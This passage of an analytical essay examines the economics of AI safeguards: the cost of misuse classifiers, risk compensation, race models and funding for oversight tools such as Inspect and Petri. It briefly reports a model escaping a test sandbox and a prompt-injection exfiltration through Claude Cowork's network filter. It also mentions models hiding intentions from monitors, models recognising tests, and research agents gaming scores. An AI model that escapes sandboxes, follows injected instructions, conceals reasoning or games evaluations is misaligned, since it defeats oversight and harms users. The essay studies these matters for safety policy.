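| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement over K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the measure slowed the increase in risk without reversing it. The model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, but there is no published score for the version without the removal, so the side effects on ordinary programming are unknown.

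InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that push the absolute limit of hacking ability. Consistent with that aim, its model scored 81%, below DeepSeek's, whereas a score of 90.5% would have put it ahead. Because attackers could already download a better model, Moonshot's restraint by itself prevented little harm. It would matter more if every open-weight lab followed the same norm.

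Cheap classifiers were not a real alternative to removing data for Moonshot, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the classifiers out. Removing data is harder to undo. Moonshot also had reasons other than moral concern. K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test sandbox, and about a week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware. Moonshot must have planned the removal before that proposal, though it may have expected the controls.

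### How cost shapes the rules

Governments consider cost when they choose rules. In the early 1960s, California required pollution controls on cars only after enough developers had shown that their devices could meet a set limit at a reasonable price. Under a policy like this, a cheaper device leads to a legal requirement, which leads to adoption, so the law and the lower price both contribute to it.

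The 47-day limit on website certificates likewise came only after the tools for automatic renewal had matured. Misuse classifiers may now be mature enough to require as well. A law requiring them in early 2025 would have added about 24% to the cost of running a model, and labs would have fought it. The added cost is now 1%, so labs no longer have a good objection based on compute, though they still have one based on mistaken refusals.

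The opposite danger is a law that requires only what firms already do. SB 53 required labs to publish safety frameworks after a dozen companies had already done so. Such a law can still prevent backsliding and bind companies that never volunteered, but it may have as little effect as American building codes for insulation had.

Labs also influence what lawmakers believe is affordable. The carmakers' forecasts show the risk of relying on an industry's own estimates, and OpenAI's 20% figure is useful partly because the company published it while already bearing that overhead. A lab in that position may want a law that requires the same of others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose safety and security requirements on frontier developers, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be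 required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI may sincerely believe this, but it would also gain if its rivals had to bear the same overhead.

### Regulation first or cheap tools first?

People who favour regulation first can point out that no price cut is enough when a firm gains nothing from a safeguard. Catalytic converters sold poorly until the law gave carmakers a reason to buy them, and internet providers still let packets with forged addresses leave their networks although filters cost almost nothing. A rule also creates paying customers for whoever invents a better tool, which a research grant does not. Firms that must comply learn the real cost instead of guessing. Nobody would have had much reason to make clean cars cheaper if governments had waited in 1970 for the price to fall.

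The case for developing cheap tools before writing rules is that a tested, inexpensive tool gives regulators something definite to require and gives companies fewer grounds for delay. When Congress regulated car exhaust, converters had already worked in experiments with unleaded petrol, and inspectors could measure emissions in grams per mile. No comparable measure exists for whether a model is secretly working against its developer. A badly chosen rule could also do damage. If a law penalised labs for every alarming thought that a monitor found in a model's reasoning, labs would have a reason to train those thoughts away, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that the model might then hide its intentions. A mandate can also come decades before its results, as happened with airbags.

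Which case is stronger varies by safeguard and depends mainly on whether an outsider could check that a lab had complied. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that a legal limit on subtle misalignment would be close to meaningless until researchers have better tests. Containment is much closer to car exhaust, because an inspector could measure what share of a lab's agents run under a monitor and how long the lab takes to stop one that escapes, and at least one lab already pays for the technology. A first rule could be as simple as the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set itself in August.

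## Whether cheaper safety makes AI systems safer overall

A lab can adopt a safeguard that works and still end up causing more harm. Expected harm is roughly

number of tasks × chance of failure per task × harm per failure.

Most safeguards reduce the chance of failure on each task. A lab that trusts its models more may then give them more tasks, which creates more opportunities for failure, or access to more important systems, where each failure can do more harm.

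Suppose a lab's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $50,000. The lab can expect 100 accidents and $5 million of harm a month. If it installs a cheap safeguard that halves the chance of an accident per task, and then gives its agents three times as many tasks, it can expect 150 accidents and $7.5 million of harm a month, 50% more than before.

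If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident on each task, total harm falls as long as the lab less than doubles its number of tasks. With a safeguard that prevents 90% of accidents, the lab could run almost ten times as many tasks and still cause less total harm. But if wider access also doubles the harm from each accident, halving the chance of one leaves total harm unchanged, even with no extra tasks.

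A better component can do harm in other ways too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of more accurate object detection, which makes surveillance more effective.

### Peltzman's argument about cars

Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a protection has made each risk smaller, or made it feel smaller. The best-known case is American car safety. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices the government required in cars. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit by taking more risks.

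A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so some people will drive faster. The extra speed also endangers pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect. Peltzman's data suggested that car safety rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a smaller effect or none. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefit was much larger. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

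*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5–9%. Most estimates showed no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, although a rise would be expected if belted drivers had become more reckless. The main exception was that, when the analysis gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four estimates after states tightened an existing law.

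The evidence that people offset much of a safety gain by taking more risk is weaker than it looks. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, but they did not observe how anyone drove. Their sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse.

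Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, with a margin of error from a cut of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. They compare this estimate with an engineering forecast of up to 40%, but elsewhere in the paper they give that forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If the 20% forecast is the right comparison, their best estimate implies that drivers offset none of the airbags' benefit.

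Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that seat belts reduce deaths by 40–60% according to crash tests and police reports, and by about 10% according to studies of whole states. They attribute the gap to changes in driving and to careful people being more likely to wear belts. But some of the state studies measure the effect of a law, which not everyone obeys. If a law raises belt use from 30% to 50%, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, deaths will fall by about 10% even if nobody drives differently.

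The point about careful people applies to AI as well. The labs that adopt the most safeguards may have been the most careful anyway, so comparing their accident records with those of other labs would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

Professional racing offers the strongest evidence that people can fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than commuters do, because it can win them a race rather than save them a few minutes. A lab competing to release the best model is probably more like the racing driver.

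### Anthropic gives its agents more access

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine. The company also tells developers that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and gives the example of a container that lets Claude Code run unattended.

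Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage keeps growing with the models' abilities and access. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic had another reason to expand access. Its agents could now do work that once took a person or a team, so keeping them out meant giving up more useful work. A company might give a more useful agent more access even if the agent were no safer.

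Relaxing oversight may also do little harm if the oversight was poor. Human reviewers missed most of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a boundary that blocks most such commands could easily be an improvement.

The danger is that a boundary has a gap while nobody is monitoring the agent. Claude Cowork's network filter, for example, had to let the agent contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed this because it checked only the destination, which was on its approved list. Anthropic has since closed this gap, but the more an agent can reach, the more damage the next one could do.

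### When more use is worth the risk

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if it leads to more accidents, because the extra tasks have value. If each task in the example is worth $20, the lab's million tasks originally produced $20 million of value and $5 million of harm. After the change, three million tasks produce $60 million of value and $7.5 million of harm. The net benefit rises from $15 million to $52.5 million.

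This defence is good if the people who benefit also bear the harm, or can compensate those who do. It is much weaker if the harm falls on outsiders, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's argument. It fails for a catastrophe that nobody could reverse or compensate for.

The extra tasks may also replace more dangerous work. Suppose the two million extra tasks would otherwise have gone to a rival's agents, which still cause one accident in 10,000 tasks. The safeguard then cuts the two companies' combined accidents from 300 to 150. Total harm still falls as long as more than a quarter of the extra tasks would have gone to the rival. A lab therefore can't tell from its own accident count whether its safeguard helped, because the answer depends on who would have done the extra work and how safely.

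### How a careful lab could become more dangerous

*Notes on risk compensation* works out the logic for one lab with no competitors. The lab takes the amount of safety research as given and chooses how capable a system to deploy. The system either causes a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to the lab, or is safe. In symbols, the lab chooses x to maximise

(x + v) × e^(−x/w).

Here x is capability, w is the amount of safety research, and v is how much the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The second factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The best choice is x = w − v, or no AI at all if w is less than v.

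Suppose v is 1. With one unit of safety research, the lab deploys nothing and the risk is zero. With two units, it chooses a capability of 1 and accepts a 39% risk. With four, it chooses a capability of 3 and accepts a 53% risk. The additional safety research makes the lab willing to deploy dangerous systems that it would otherwise not have deployed. The post compares this to aviation, where hardly anybody would die in plane crashes if planes were still as unsafe as the Wright brothers' prototypes.

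The numbers are extreme because the model lets the lab keep gaining from greater capability. If capability cannot go above 3, more safety research eventually reduces the risk, to 22% with 12 units of research and about 10% with 30. Aviation followed this pattern. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

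*Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring the trade-off between safety and performance, reaches a similar conclusion. Small improvements in safety may encourage more recklessness at companies that are already fairly cautious. Total safety rises only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach their maximum achievable performance.

A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that risk compensation requires labs to be holding back a lot because of safety concerns. If labs are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety research, so the research reduces risk. The commenter doubted that labs were holding back that much.

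By 2026, some labs were sometimes holding back. OpenAI had paused training twice, and in April Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anthropic expects to release models of similar ability more widely as safeguards mature and others strengthen their defences. Better safeguards would then lead directly to wider use of dangerous abilities, as the model predicts. Whether total risk rises depends on how effective the safeguards are by then.

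### What cheaper compute does to a race

Competition can also lead labs to trade a safety improvement for more performance. In the race model from Jensen and colleagues, introduced earlier, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of all labs' total performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, no lab gets that payoff and every lab takes a loss. In the basic version, any lab can cause the disaster, not just the winner.

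When compute becomes cheaper, identical labs buy more of it for both safety and performance. They become safer only if the extra compute spent on safety improves it (α) more than the higher performance reduces it (θβ). Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra. They found this condition by computing the labs' best strategies for many sets of parameter values, so it is well tested but not proven.

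A discount for one lab has less predictable effects. If it is large enough, the rival can no longer compete, which leaves the favoured lab free to be very safe. A small discount can make a disaster more likely by encouraging either lab to cut corners. Even helping the more cautious lab can backfire, because its rival may take more risks to keep up. In the plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

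A safeguard that becomes cheaper on its own raises A, the productivity of safety compute, but the gain can also go toward performance. If α is 0.5 and A rises by 41%, a lab can halve its safety compute and stay as safe as before. It can then use the freed compute to improve performance, which makes safety harder.

Other race models suggest that a safeguard has to add little delay as well as be cheap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which competition leads to a race to the bottom on safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) treats cost and speed separately. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves more slowly than an unsafe one, which pays nothing.

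Suppose the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, a round is worth $10 million and safety costs $1 million. If nobody catches the unsafe developer and no disaster occurs, it earns $6 million and the safe one earns $3 million after paying for safety. Making the safeguard free raises the safe developer's earnings only to $4 million. The two earn the same only if the safeguard also stops slowing development.

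Time also matters more than spending in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, based on an outside scenario, that this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk to 53.6%. A common limit on the pace of research would extend the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1%.

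The first policy achieves less partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the compute makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. A cheaper tool that gets more safety from the same compute would have similar limits. The exact percentages depend on the scenario, but the model shows how labs could spend far more on safety and still face a high risk because they are moving too fast.

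### Does safety research leave reckless labs ahead?

A 2026 forum post goes further and argues that safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. In *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, "P(doom)" means the probability that AI kills everyone or does comparable damage. The argument has four premises:

- Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
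- Labs with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy, cautious labs adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than reckless labs do.

Each new safeguard therefore slows the cautious labs, and the reckless ones pull ahead. Their lead grows because better models attract investment and help build the next ones. The post's remedy is to spend more on advocacy and regulation, so that every lab has to meet the same standards.

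The second premise, which the post calls perhaps the weakest, depends on safeguards slowing a lab down considerably. Suppose two equally capable labs each improve by 5% a month, and one adopts a safeguard that slows its progress in proportion to the safeguard's compute overhead. If the overhead is 24%, the lab without the safeguard will be about 25% ahead after two years, but if the overhead is 1%, its lead will be only about 1%, which one good idea could reverse.

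Lower costs weaken the fourth premise too. Only one of the ten invented labs adopted the safeguard when its overhead was 23.7%, but nine did when it was 1%. Some safety work also improves the product, as training InstructGPT to follow instructions did, so a reckless lab would want it as much as a cautious one.

The argument is stronger for research that uncovers new dangers. If researchers show that a model needs another month of tests, a cautious lab will wait and a reckless one may not. Even cheap tests can cause expensive delays, because a lab that finds a serious problem has to trace and fix it. Research that makes a known safeguard cheaper does not add to what a cautious lab must do.

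There is also little sign so far of the gap that the post predicts. The post acknowledges that the leading labs have similar capabilities despite their different safety standards. The prediction may still prove correct if AI's growing role in AI research turns small leads into large ones. In that case, even a 1% overhead would matter more than in the example, though still much less than a 24% overhead.

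### When a cheap measure replaces a better one

A cheap safeguard can also make a lab less safe by removing its reason to buy a better one. Suppose a lab expects to lose $50 million a year from accidents. An expensive monitor costs $20 million and prevents 95% of the harm, so the lab buys it and saves a net $27.5 million.

Now suppose somebody invents a monitor that costs $1 million and prevents 80% of the harm. Using it alone leaves the lab $39 million better off than having no monitor. Only $10 million of harm to the lab remains, so adding the expensive monitor would save at most $9.5 million and is no longer worth $20 million. The lab comes out ahead by switching to the cheaper monitor, but accidents now do it $10 million of harm instead of $2.5 million. If outsiders bear four times as much harm as the lab, total harm rises from $12.5 million to $50 million, an increase far larger than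 the lab's savings.

The cheap monitor would still be an improvement for a lab that couldn't afford the expensive one, so whether it makes the industry safer depends on how many labs would otherwise have had something better.

*Notes on risk compensation* uses the term "crowding out" for when safety work by outsiders leads a lab to do less of its own, and distinguishes this from risk compensation. For example, a lab that gets a free monitor from a nonprofit might move its own monitoring team to other work.

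In coding agents, a default safeguard could lead some users to skip another that they would have set up themselves. Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", but only the classifier is on by default in Claude Code. Some users presumably rely on the classifier alone, which is an improvement if they used to skip every check, but not if they would otherwise have set up a sandbox. Nobody has published figures on how many people are in each group.

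A lab can avoid some of this displacement by using the cheap measure to decide where to apply the expensive one. Suppose the lab sets the $1 million monitor to flag more activity, so that it passes 5% of all activity, including 90% of the dangerous cases, to the $20 million monitor. If the expensive monitor's cost is proportional to the activity it checks, the two together cost $2 million and prevent about 86% of the harm. The lab would pay the extra $1 million because doing so avoids another $2.75 million of losses. But the pair lets through almost three times as much harm as the expensive monitor would if it checked everything.

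## Funding cheap oversight tools

Somebody has to pay to develop a cheap monitor before any lab can adopt it. Suppose one would cost $10 million to build and be worth $3 million to each of ten labs. Together, the labs would gain $20 million after covering that cost, but a lab that built the monitor alone and gave it away would lose $7 million. Each lab therefore has a reason to wait for another to build it, which economists call free riding. Selling the monitor might not solve this, because labs may not want to run a competitor's software on their private traffic.

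If an outside grant pays for an oversight tool, no lab has to be the first to fund it. Outside funding also supported Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit service whose free certificates helped small websites adopt HTTPS.

### What Let's Encrypt costs and who pays

| Date | Websites served | Yearly cost | Cost per website |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 46 million | $2.61 million | 5.7 cents |
| Early 2020 | 192 million | $3.35 million | 1.7 cents |
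| Late 2024 | 492 million | $4.0–5.2 million (estimate) | 0.8–1.1 cents |

The number of websites using Let's Encrypt quadrupled between 2017 and 2020, while its staff grew only from 11 people to 13 (Let's Encrypt, 2020), so each additional website cost about half a cent a year.

The 2024 cost is an estimate because the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, has taken on other projects. ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group*, a record of its tax filings, lists total spending of $7.93 million that year. According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt accounted for 50.8% of ISRG's spending in the first ten months of 2025. Adding a proportional share of administration and fundraising brings that to about 66%. The table applies these two percentages to the 2024 total.

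Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, and Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) puts the number at over 750 million in November 2026. If spending has stayed near its 2024 level, the service now costs 0.5–0.7 cents per website. In 2015, the cheapest certificates cost about $5 a year. At that price, certificates for the 192 million websites Let's Encrypt served in early 2020 would have cost $960 million a year, although many owners would have gone without them.

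Most of Let's Encrypt's budget goes to keeping an existing service running. *What It Costs to Run Let's Encrypt* (Aas, 2016) lists a 2017 budget of $2.91 million, including $2.06 million for staff. Five of the ten employees ran the systems and three wrote software.

A small group of technology companies and nonprofits paid for Let's Encrypt at first. ISRG's *Public benefit Internet infrastructure is not a "one-and-done" project* names Mozilla, Google, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among them, and says they recognised the project's value to society. Some also had a commercial reason. Automattic, OVH and Shopify, the three hosting companies that relied on Let's Encrypt most in 2016, were all early sponsors. Certificates could have cost a host with a million customers $69 million a year, more than 20 times Let's Encrypt's whole budget. Free riding is a smaller problem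 when one user saves enough to fund the service for everybody.

ISRG's income now comes from more sources. In 2025, 40% came from sponsorships, 24% from grants and 23% from other contributions. Its finances are still unsteady. In 2023, ISRG took in $5.2 million and spent $7.8 million, leaving net assets equal to about five months of spending. The next year it had a surplus of $1.6 million. ISRG writes that fundraising is hardest for ongoing work that keeps succeeding. Donors may prefer to start something new, or may assume that a service everyone relies on already has enough money.

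### A rule for comparing grants

A funder who wants to reduce harm can compare grants with a simple formula:

value per dollar = (N × r × q) / G.

N is the number of developers who adopt a safeguard because of the grant, and r is the harm each of them then prevents. q is the chance that nobody would have built the tool without the grant, and G is the size of the grant.

In a hypothetical example, a funder can spend $2 million to make one of two tools cheaper for 40 small AI developers.

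| | Agent monitor | Misuse screen |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead before and after the grant | 30% → 15% | 6% → 4% |
| Developers who newly adopt it (N) | 3 | 12 |
| Harm each prevents per year (r) | $4 million | $2 million |
| Chance nobody else would build it (q) | 80% | 50% |
| Harm prevented per year, per dollar of grant | $4.80 | $6.00 |

The misuse screen is the better choice because 12 developers would accept an overhead of 5% but not 6%. This outweighs its disadvantages compared with the monitor: its overhead falls by 2 points instead of 15, it prevents half as much harm per developer, and somebody else is more likely to build it. If q for the screen were below 40%, the monitor would be better.

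Developers who already use a tool don't count towards N, since a lower price saves them money but prevents no further harm unless they use the tool on more of their traffic. The value of r is smaller if a developer takes more risks because it has the safeguard, and can be negative if the developer drops a better safeguard. The formula also assumes that the project succeeds, so a project with a one-in-three chance of success is worth a third of the value the formula gives.

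N is the hardest number to find because it depends on thresholds that nobody has published. A funder could ask developers to sign an agreement to install the tool once its overhead falls to a stated level. That would be much better evidence than a survey of how much overhead they would accept, because a developer that doesn't want a monitor has every reason to blame the overhead.

The value of q also often depends on when a lab would have built the screen without the grant, not just whether it would have. If the lab would have built the same screen two years later, the grant adds only two years of protection.

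### Where labs would pay anyway

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both developed cheap misuse classifiers with their own staff. A lab that spends $1.2 billion a year running its models would save about $270 million a year by cutting a safeguard's overhead from 23.7% to 1%, so it needs no grant to do that work. This means q is close to zero for a tool that mainly cuts computing costs for a large lab already using it.

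Outside funding should matter more when the people who could build a tool would gain little from it. For example, a lab benefits from testing its own models, but much less from building evaluation software that makes it easy for outsiders to find faults in them.

Users of open-weight models can leave out separate classifiers, so researchers have to look for protections inside the model, such as training it on data without dangerous material or making its refusals hard to remove. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) includes both among its topics and offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company had just released open-weight models of its own, so it has a direct interest in the results. The credits cover only computing, not researchers' salaries.

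The same engineering work takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. Installing a monitor for $500,000 would take 0.05% of a $1 billion budget and 5% of a $10 million one. Smaller developers also have less ordinary traffic to use when setting a monitor's thresholds. A shared set of test data, or a ready-made monitor for a popular open-weight model, would save many of them from each doing the same work.

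Independent measurement of overhead may be the cheapest item to fund. The figures of 1% for Anthropic's classifiers and 20% for OpenAI's monitoring come from the companies themselves. If developers overestimate a safeguard's overhead, as C++ programmers did with bounds checks, a trusted measurement can lead more of them to adopt it even if the tool itself doesn't improve.

### Inspect and Petri

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. It gives researchers a standard way to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed records. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed to the main toolkit.

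There is also some evidence that organisations use Inspect, as well as contribute to it. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. It said that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for agents. METR built its platform for running evaluations on top of Inspect and contributes improvements. These examples come from AISI, which has reason to choose the most favourable ones, but they do show two organisations avoiding work that each would otherwise have paid for separately.

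If 30 organisations each saved six months of an engineer's time at $20,000 a month, they would save $3.6 million in total. That wouldn't directly prevent any harm, because a test only finds a problem. A test's effect on safety depends on whether the lab then fixes the problem or delays a release.

Besides testing software, AISI's engineers needed somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track requests to model providers, and computers large enough for the biggest open-weight models. In 2026, AISI published how it handled these needs in an Engineering Playbook, with code where it could, because most teams had been solving the same problems from scratch.

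Labs have released tools too. Anthropic's Petri uses AI agents to hold long conversations with a model and look for deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. In the first published test, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

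Anthropic built Petri for its own needs, so a grant for the first version would probably have changed little. Outside money is better spent on upkeep. Models have become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that catches unrealistic behaviour by the testing agent, and rewrote many of the starting instructions. It expected these changes to help even when a model's suspicion of a test does not show in its output, but did not yet have concrete evidence of how much. Anthropic says the next version can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. If a team stopped maintaining such a tool, it would still be free, but its results would soon become much less informative.

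In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Other labs may be more willing to use a tool that a competitor doesn't control. But Meridian Labs, rather than a company with billions in revenue, now has to fund its upkeep.

### Who funds safety tools and research

The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, is one of the larger public programmes, but it covers alignment research broadly, so only part of its money could go towards cheaper tools. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and AISI later announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants. The UK government put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million of the £27 million total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Schmidt Sciences, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Grants can reach £1 million each. The government announced a second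 round, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Philanthropists can pay for organisations as well as projects. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the foundation Coefficient Giving made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after its models attacked Hugging Face. The grant was more than ten times Let's Encrypt's 2020 budget. It paid for an outside team that already knew how to investigate misbehaving agents, and OpenAI could not have arranged such a team at short notice. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found new safety organisations, and the OpenAI Foundation has made technical work on "AI resilience" one of its first three programmes.

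Much more philanthropic money may become available. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late November 2026. The projection covers giving to every cause.

Money from this source tends to disappear when AI companies do badly. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks funders how likely the leading labs are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was at least 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That may be true of research on future models, but companies would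 still be running their existing models, and someone would have to maintain the monitors. A tool whose maintainer had five months of reserves, as ISRG did at the end of 2023, might not survive the wait for new donors. Funders could reduce this danger by paying for several years of upkeep in advance while money is plentiful.

### AI agents as safety researchers

A grant funds more work if the work becomes cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip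 and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never had access to. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

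An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Training and testing the models costs extra.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues also checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged some other ability without anyone noticing.

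Agents can also help train models much closer to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

All of this depended on people having already built good tests. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping for a luckier score. This was fairly easy to catch because the rules were clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in research without such a test, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a lab confident in an unsafe model. This could happen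 even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

Cheaper research lowers both G and q in the formula. Suppose AI agents cut the cost of developing a tool from $2 million to $200,000. If q stayed at 50%, a dollar would do ten times as much good. But more people could now afford to build the tool, and if q fell to 10%, a dollar would do only twice as much. It would then be better to fund tests for new kinds of failure, and people to check the agents' work, than methods that any lab could find over a weekend.

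### Grants, prizes, purchases and defaults

A funder pays a grant before the work is done, and so loses the money if the project fails. Grants suit small nonprofits that cannot finance themselves, and they can cover upkeep. The funder can still ask for specific results. In November 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract of more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare its certificates for quantum computers. Let's Encrypt is developing a method that covers a whole batch of certificates with one signature, because simply replacing today's signatures with ones that a quantum computer could not forge would slow connections and cause some to fail. The contract runs to the end of 2027 and covers work on technical standards, a reliable public launch, and help for website owners.

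A funder pays a prize only if the project succeeds. If a project has a 40% chance of working, a $2.5 million prize costs the funder as much on average as a $1 million grant. The builder has to fund the work in the meantime and may want a larger prize to compensate for the risk. A prize also needs a target that is hard to game. For example, a prize for a classifier with less than 1% overhead might go to one that recognises little beyond the judges' test questions. A prize also doesn't cover costs in the years after the award. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers gave a $36,864 cryptography bounty to ISRG. That would have covered less than two days of ISRG's spending in 2024.

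A funder can also promise to subsidize a product that does not exist yet. For example, it might cover up to $100,000 of the cost for each of the first 20 small developers to install a monitor that passes an independent test. The funder would pay at most $2 million if all 20 sign up and $500,000 if five do. It no longer has to guess N, and potential builders of the monitor know there will be customers, as carmakers' suppliers did once Congress had limited exhaust emissions. Some of the money will go to developers who would have bought the monitor anyway.

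For tools that already exist, paying for integration may do more than another price cut. Let's Encrypt spread largely through hosting software such as cPanel. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, has since supported a Rust version of sudo, the program that lets administrators run commands with full control of a computer. The original sudo is written in C and has a long history of memory errors. Work on the new version began in 2022, and Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, included it in its October 2025 release. Users of earlier Ubuntu versions have to opt in. ISRG's whole memory-safety programme took only 6.8% of its spending in 2025.

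A funder could pay a company that hosts open-weight models to run a misuse classifier unless the customer turns it off. One agreement might reach thousands of developers, most of whom would never have looked for one. The hosting company could turn the classifier off when the funding ended, so the funder would want to know who will pay for it after the first few years.

### The case for stronger, more expensive methods

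Counting adopters can mislead a funder if most of the danger comes from a few labs. Suppose one frontier lab accounts for 90% of the risk of a catastrophe and 20 small developers share the rest. A cheap screen that cuts the risk by 2% at every small developer reduces the total by 0.2%, while an expensive method that cuts it by 30% at the frontier lab reduces the total by 27%. The formula accounts for this difference only if the funder estimates r separately for each adopter.

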